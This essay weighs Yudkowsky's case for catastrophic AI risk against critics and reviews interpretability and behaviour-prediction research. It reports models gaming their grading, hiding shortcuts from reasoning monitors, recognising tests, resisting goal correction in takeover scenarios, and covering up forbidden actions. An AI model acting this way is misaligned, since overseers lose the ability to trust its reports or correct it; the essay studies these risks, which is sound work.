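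To support the premise about goals, Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine a map of all possible minds, with every human inside one tiny circle. Two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. He also argues that an AI doesn't need to hate people to harm them, because it can use their atoms for something else. The economist Bryan Caplan published a list of premises that Yudkowsky had sent him, which begins with the claim that intelligence can serve almost any goal (Caplan, 2016). Caplan thinks an AI disaster is unlikely, but in *So Far* he agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

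That is a modest point of agreement. Developers train a mind on human writing and reward it for behaviour they like, so they aren't picking one from the map at random. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, argued in 2022 that animal breeding is a better comparison than natural selection. He thought that if people carefully bred humans to be friendly and to accept correction, the results would quite likely be friendly, at least across the range of abilities humans have now. He was less sure about minds far beyond that range.

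Yudkowsky's argument that AI will become very powerful relies mainly on self-improvement. He compares self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by slowly piling up uranium and graphite. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 further ones, a single improvement produces about 1,700 in all and the process dies out. If the average is 1.0006, the process can grow without limit. A small, gradual change in the AI could therefore have a sudden, enormous effect. In one scenario he imagines, a fast AI that can design proteins has them made to order and uses them to build molecular machinery, all in about a week.

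The comparison explains how a sudden jump could happen, but it is no reason to think AI research has a threshold like the reactor's. Yudkowsky gives three reasons for assuming large jumps, but only one is a reason to believe they will occur, which is that they strike him as probable. The other two are that the assumption is cautious and that it discourages people from proposing to build AI without really understanding it.

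The premise that mistakes can't be corrected follows fairly easily if the other two are true. An AI with the wrong goal has a reason to stop people from changing that goal, and if it is smarter than they are, it will probably succeed. But if its power grows slowly, people may notice the problem while they can still fix it.

### "Grown, not crafted"

Yudkowsky restated the case with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe modern AI as "grown, not crafted" because engineers write the training program and choose the data, but nobody designs the resulting mind.

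Yudkowsky argues that training for a behaviour does not reliably produce a mind that wants it. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, for example by eating energy-rich food. But people acquired a liking for sweetness itself, and once they could, they invented sweeteners with hardly any calories. An AI that learns to please its users may likewise end up wanting something that went along with pleasing them during training, and may pursue it in a quite different way when it has more options.

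In the 2008 post, Yudkowsky used alchemy to represent the work of people who could not build AI because they lacked a theory. In the book, he and Soares apply the comparison to the effort to make AI safe, which they call an alchemy, not a science. This change fits the progress made in between. By 2025, developers could build something like the AI they had sought, but Yudkowsky and Soares think their methods for controlling it are still hopeful guesses.

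The new version of the argument no longer depends on an AI rewriting its own code. The goal can go wrong in the first training run, and a company can get a more powerful system by training a larger one. Self-improvement would make matters worse, but the calculation about 100 rewrites is no longer central. The argument still depends on the AI becoming powerful enough to defeat humanity and on the error being irreversible. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach for repairs after launch. Developers can experiment only on AIs too weak to take over, but the solution has to work the first time on one that could.

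Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, objected in her 2025 review that the book relies on a sharp break between weak and powerful AI without defending it enough. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can use what they learn from its failures on the next one. This seems to me the most important weakness in the book's argument, though the argument keeps some force even if progress is gradual.

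 There would still be a first model able to take over if it tried, and its developers might not know which one it was.

The founders of Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI, complained the same year that the theory is unfalsifiable. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a dangerous AI to behave well until it is strong enough not to, so the fact that existing models mostly do what people ask hardly counts as evidence against strange hidden desires. The theory could still be true, because a competent deceiver would behave well under observation. But Yudkowsky and Soares need other evidence for it, such as experiments on what trained models do when they think nobody is watching.

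*Understanding AI*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee's newsletter, also found the book unconvincing. Lee has long doubted that superior intelligence would be enough to take over the world, since power also depends on physical resources and other people's cooperation.

### Living with systems nobody understands

People depend on many things they don't fully understand. No one can trace how a market economy sets millions of prices, yet markets have supplied cities with food more reliably than planners who tried to work out every detail. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. If a good record is enough to justify relying on markets and medicines, it might be enough for AI too.

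The usual reply is that aspirin and markets have features that a powerful new AI would lack. Doctors had seen aspirin work in bodies much like their next patient's, so their experience resembled a test on relevant cases. Markets consist of people with familiar motives and limited power. Both sometimes cause serious harm, but society survives and can change the rules. The comparison is therefore a good argument against the idea that opaque systems are always unsafe, and it supports trusting AI in familiar uses where mistakes are tolerable. It offers little reassurance about an AI that could stop people from correcting it.

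Robin Hanson doubts that such an AI will arrive without warning. He told AI Impacts in 2019 that it was too early to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because people would know more about the problem later. In 2023 he wrote that the next great economic transition would probably last about a decade, leaving plenty of time for ordinary testing of large computer systems to reveal alignment problems.

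He also proposed a safeguard for people who disagree with him about the odds. In *Foom Liability*, Hanson observes that the disaster Yudkowsky fears requires many things to go wrong together, so there should be many more near misses than disasters. An AI might try to deceive its owners and fail, for example. He would make owners pay for any harm in such cases even if they had been careful, and would require them to carry insurance. The damages would be:

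D = (M + H) × Fᴺ

H is the harm to the victims, and N is how many of eight warning signs contributed to it, such as self-improvement, intentional deception or an AI fighting its owners for control. Lawmakers would set M above zero and F above one. Suppose H and M are each $1 million and F is 2. An accident with three warning signs would cost the owner $16 million, and one with all eight would cost $512 million.

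This scheme is attractive because it can start to work before people understand the AI or agree on how likely a catastrophe is. Insurers would have a reason to find out which precautions reduce the risk. Yudkowsky said he could see it "actually helping" if governments enforced it worldwide. But it depends on near misses coming first and on people noticing them. If an AI successfully hid its intentions, insurers would have nothing to learn from, and after a catastrophe there might be nobody left to sue.

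### Aligning AI without new insight

In a 2016 essay, Christiano started from the possibility of building AI without understanding it. He considered "prosaic" AI, meaning AI as capable as a human that developers build without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He thought that nobody would know how to align it, and that building it would not necessarily teach them how. He agreed with Yudkowsky up to this point, but concluded that researchers should work on aligning such systems using existing methods instead of waiting for a better theory.

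His main proposal was iterated amplification. A person answers hard questions with help from several copies of an AI assistant, which lets them do better than they could alone. Developers then train a new assistant to imitate the whole team, and the person uses copies of it to answer still harder questions. If each step preserves the assistant's good intentions, human judgment can guide systems much more capable than any human, without anyone having to write down a complete theory of intelligence or human values.

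In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano was relatively optimistic about this approach and thought it probably shared subproblems with whatever solution turned out to work. He also cared more than Yudkowsky's institute did about making aligned AI competitive with unaligned AI. Competitiveness is a serious practical advantage, because a safe design helps little if everyone else builds a more capable one by unsafe methods.

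Yudkowsky replied in 2018 that he did not expect such a complicated recursive scheme to work on the first try. Small errors could build up from one round to the next, much as they could when an AI rewrites itself. Christiano hoped that people could check and correct the assistant at every round, so that errors would not build up unnoticed.

By late 2026 Christiano was nonetheless alarmed about what would happen in practice. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November, he said he thought there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as reported in *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, 2026). The worry is that training rewards models for high scores and not for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. A developer can see the score go up whether a model is helping people or gaming the grading.

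## How well today's models are understood and how predictable they are

A developer can try to find out whether a model is helping people or gaming its grading by looking inside the network, or by testing the model and using the results to predict how it will behave elsewhere. Yudkowsky's safety claim is strongest if neither method works.

Engineers understand the training procedure and know exactly what arithmetic the finished network performs. But they don't know why that arithmetic results in the behaviour they see, as Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* noted in 2023.

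Soares and Yudkowsky make a similar point in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to their book. If someone asks how a car's differential lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds, an answer about gears is useful, while an answer about quantum fields would be true but unhelpful. They also contrast language models with Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov at chess. Nobody can explain every number inside a language model, but Deep Blue's engineers could have done so for their machine, since they would not have put in a number without knowing what it was for.

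### How researchers find a concept and test it

Researchers often start with single neurons. A neuron in a language model combines numbers from earlier in the network into one number, its activation, and passes it on. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and collect the passages where a neuron's activation is strongest. If those passages are all about ships, they guess that the neuron detects ships. They could be wrong in the same way as the network in the tank story, because the passages may have something else in common. To test the guess, they change the activation and check whether the model's output changes as the guess implies.

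Soares and Yudkowsky describe a demonstration from 2024, when language models tended to say that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, asked a small open model the question and looked at which neurons were most active on the word "bigger". Several related to the September 11 attacks, dates or Bible verses, and among dates and verses 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those neurons, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky writes that he started applauding, because he had never seen anyone find a fault inside a language model's reasoning and remove it. He adds that the same repair would have been trivial in an ordinary five-line program.

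Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, applied the method on a larger scale. They work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and studied an open model called Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents ran experiments on its neurons and wrote a short description of each neuron they studied. The researchers then tested the descriptions in several ways:

- Another model read a description and had to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text. It was right 95% of the time.
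- The researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse. They then replaced its strong activations with ones that another model had guessed, word by word, from the description. The guesses repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.
- The agents used the descriptions to write new text, and it activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion words and word pieces.

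The last test is probably the most convincing, because a vague or mistaken description would not help much in writing such a text. The second test shows that a short description leaves out a lot, even for strong activations. Tigges and colleagues argue that strong activations matter most. When they zeroed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the part of the network they studied, the model's average error in predicting text rose by only 2.9%.

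### Experts' estimates of how much they understand

Dario Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that AI developers do not understand how their own creations work, and that this is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". As Anthropic's chief executive, he had little commercial reason to say this. The steam engine is not a full precedent, because Newcomen could have said what each part of his engine was for, even though he had no theory of heat.

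Amodei's figures suggest that researchers had identified only a small fraction of the concepts in a model. Anthropic had found more than 30 million "features" in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. A feature is a combination of neurons that corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as hedging or the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers amplified the bridge feature, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million is at most 3% of them.

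Amodei said he would bet on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. By these forecasts, powerful AI could arrive several years before the tools for checking it. Amodei drew this conclusion himself and called for more research, and for export controls on chips to allow more time for it.

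Soares and Yudkowsky answer the question in their title with "No." They guess that interpretability has come between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to being able to deal with AI's most serious problems, a very wide range for which they give no calculation. They still say they once urged a large foundation to spend a billion dollars on the field if the foundation could find a way to do so.

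Some people have carelessly claimed the opposite. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president, and later the British Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the firm's statement, later agreed that the claim was "clearly incorrect".

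Nanda's team has since turned from reverse-engineering whole networks to more limited problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains. The paper's motivating example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes recognised that it was being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can pass every test. The researchers therefore suppressed the internal activity that went with this recognition, which they could do without understanding the rest of the network.

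Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team used to aim mainly to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but now prioritises work likely to help with safety within 18 months. Part of his reason is that the company urgently needs to explain misbehaviour that has already happened. The change is therefore stronger evidence that nobody expects full understanding soon than that it is impossible.

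Nanda and Lindsey also contributed to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a survey that concludes that the field's methods need conceptual as well as practical improvement. A larger budget may therefore not be enough, because money can more easily speed up a method that works than supply a missing idea.

### "Already clean"?

The pessimism rested partly on the puzzling finding that a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called "superposition", was that a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron. In a 2023 paper, Anthropic concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. Most researchers turned to features, which they find by training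 a second network to separate the concepts mixed together in the first network's neurons.

Nick Cammarata, who helped to discover the puzzling neurons and now works at Goodfire, thinks he and others misread them. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argued that what looked like arbitrary packing was mostly ordinary generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, reports his explanation that the neuron that responded to cats and cars detects a V shape common to both.

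Cammarata's best-known figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles", and estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He warns against taking the 90% too seriously, because it depends on what counts as a single job and on the cutoff for weak activations. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other sea voyages and to steam engines, and whether to count that as one job or three is partly subjective.

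A month later, two Anthropic researchers, Shone and Dunlap (2026), reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The two are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The John neuron also shows that automatic descriptions can be incomplete, because its existing description did not mention John.

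According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University said Cammarata's essay was little more than a hunch. That criticism was fair in October but is less fair after the November papers, which contain proper measurements. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

Hilton and Cammarata can both be right because their figures measure different things. Cammarata's is the share of neuron poles whose main job someone can name, while Hilton's concerns how much of the network's working anyone can explain. Similarly, someone could know the job titles of nine in ten employees at a bank without knowing whether the bank was about to commit fraud.

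### From single neurons to the whole model

To predict what a model will do, researchers need to know how its neurons work together. They have traced a few of these interactions, called "circuits". In Amodei's example, a model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which together with the feature for "capital" activates one for Austin. He expected a model to contain millions of circuits, of which researchers had found only a small number by hand. Tracing circuits has since become easier. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a system that traces them directly through neurons, without training a second network first.

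Larger models make the task harder. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply to Goodfire, measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active if their error is to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs for each word or piece of a word rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Counting only pairs, the possible combinations of 286,000 neurons number:

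286,000 × 285,999 / 2 ≈ 41 billion

Most of these pairs probably don't matter, but researchers have to find out which ones do. The result doesn't refute Cammarata, since a model can have many neurons that each have one clear function, and inneratom-ai has not yet tested his 90% estimate.

Another difficulty is that researchers don't understand some of the neurons. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles, so Cammarata's 2–4% is roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles. A harmful tendency could depend on some of these, or on an unfamiliar combination of neurons that researchers understand well individually.

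Researchers also derive descriptions of neurons from text they have already run through the model. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) contrasts Goodfire's results with the field's original purpose, which included anticipating harmful behaviour in untested situations. A description that is right about ordinary text may be wrong about situations unlike any in the sample, and the safety claim is mainly about those situations.

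Partial knowledge can still be valuable. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap examined models that developers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about hacking. These models do badly on tests of the subject, so they appear safer. Judging by the neurons, most of the unlearning methods seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it. Examining neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in a model. But neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained to do so, so looking inside a model is not always the best way to catch a problem.

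### Predicting behaviour from the outside

Developers can predict some things about a model without looking inside it. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes how the company accurately forecast the model's final error in predicting text, using training runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. But this error is an average over a huge number of words, so developers can infer very little from it about what the model will do when it finds a way to cheat on a programming task.

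Google reported such a case when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model in October 2026. Models of this type write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read that text for signs of trouble. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. The run was small and not part of any model Google released. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

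If the signs of cheating are a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46:

100 × 0.112 ≈ 11
126 × 0.364 ≈ 46

A developer who counted only suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, when hidden cheating had quadrupled. Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

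This is good evidence for the safety claim, because the training made the model look better while its behaviour got worse. But Google's researchers discovered what had happened by measuring the model's behaviour, without deciphering its weights. The effect was also not a complete surprise, because *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, had reported something similar in 2025. Google now cites its own result to explain why it does not penalize what models write in their reasoning. Developers can evidently learn from experience to avoid a particular danger, as long as the first instance does no lasting harm.

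Written reasoning may also become less useful as evidence. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less informative to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If written reasoning does become less useful, companies will depend more on examining their models' internal workings, which they can currently do only in part.

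Kutasov and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic report a more encouraging result in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained older Claude models in several ways and then tested how the models behaved in fictional dilemmas. In one experiment, training a model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a temptation oneself. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's written account of how Claude should act and why. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score there, but not its results in separate audits.

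The success with advice counts against the strongest form of the safety claim. It gives developers some reason to expect good behaviour in situations they did not train for, even though they can't explain in detail how the network produces it. The failure with test-like cases supports Yudkowsky's old worry that a model can learn something narrower than its developers intended. Anyone who saw only the test scores might have thought that both kinds of training had made the model better behaved in general.

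Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents improved the models by trial and error against a score, much as Sutton would have expected. But this works only for faults that people have already noticed and can measure, and an AI that hid a dangerous goal might not score badly on any test.

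Lindsey concluded in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the success that Kutasov and colleagues reported, since they too found that some methods generalize and others don't. But they had to try the methods to find out which did. Nobody has a theory of how training shapes a model's goals that would let developers predict this.

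Today's models are usually useful and do what people ask. Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, calls most of them "pretty well aligned". He says he would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection over what a typical human would, though it would be close. The safety claim, taken literally, is therefore too strong for familiar tasks, where a long record gives people good reason to expect the next answer to be harmless.

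Lindsey mentions cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and computers, and attempts by the systems to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Hubinger approves of current models but remains very worried about future ones. He bases his good opinion on models that people can still test, retrain and switch off.
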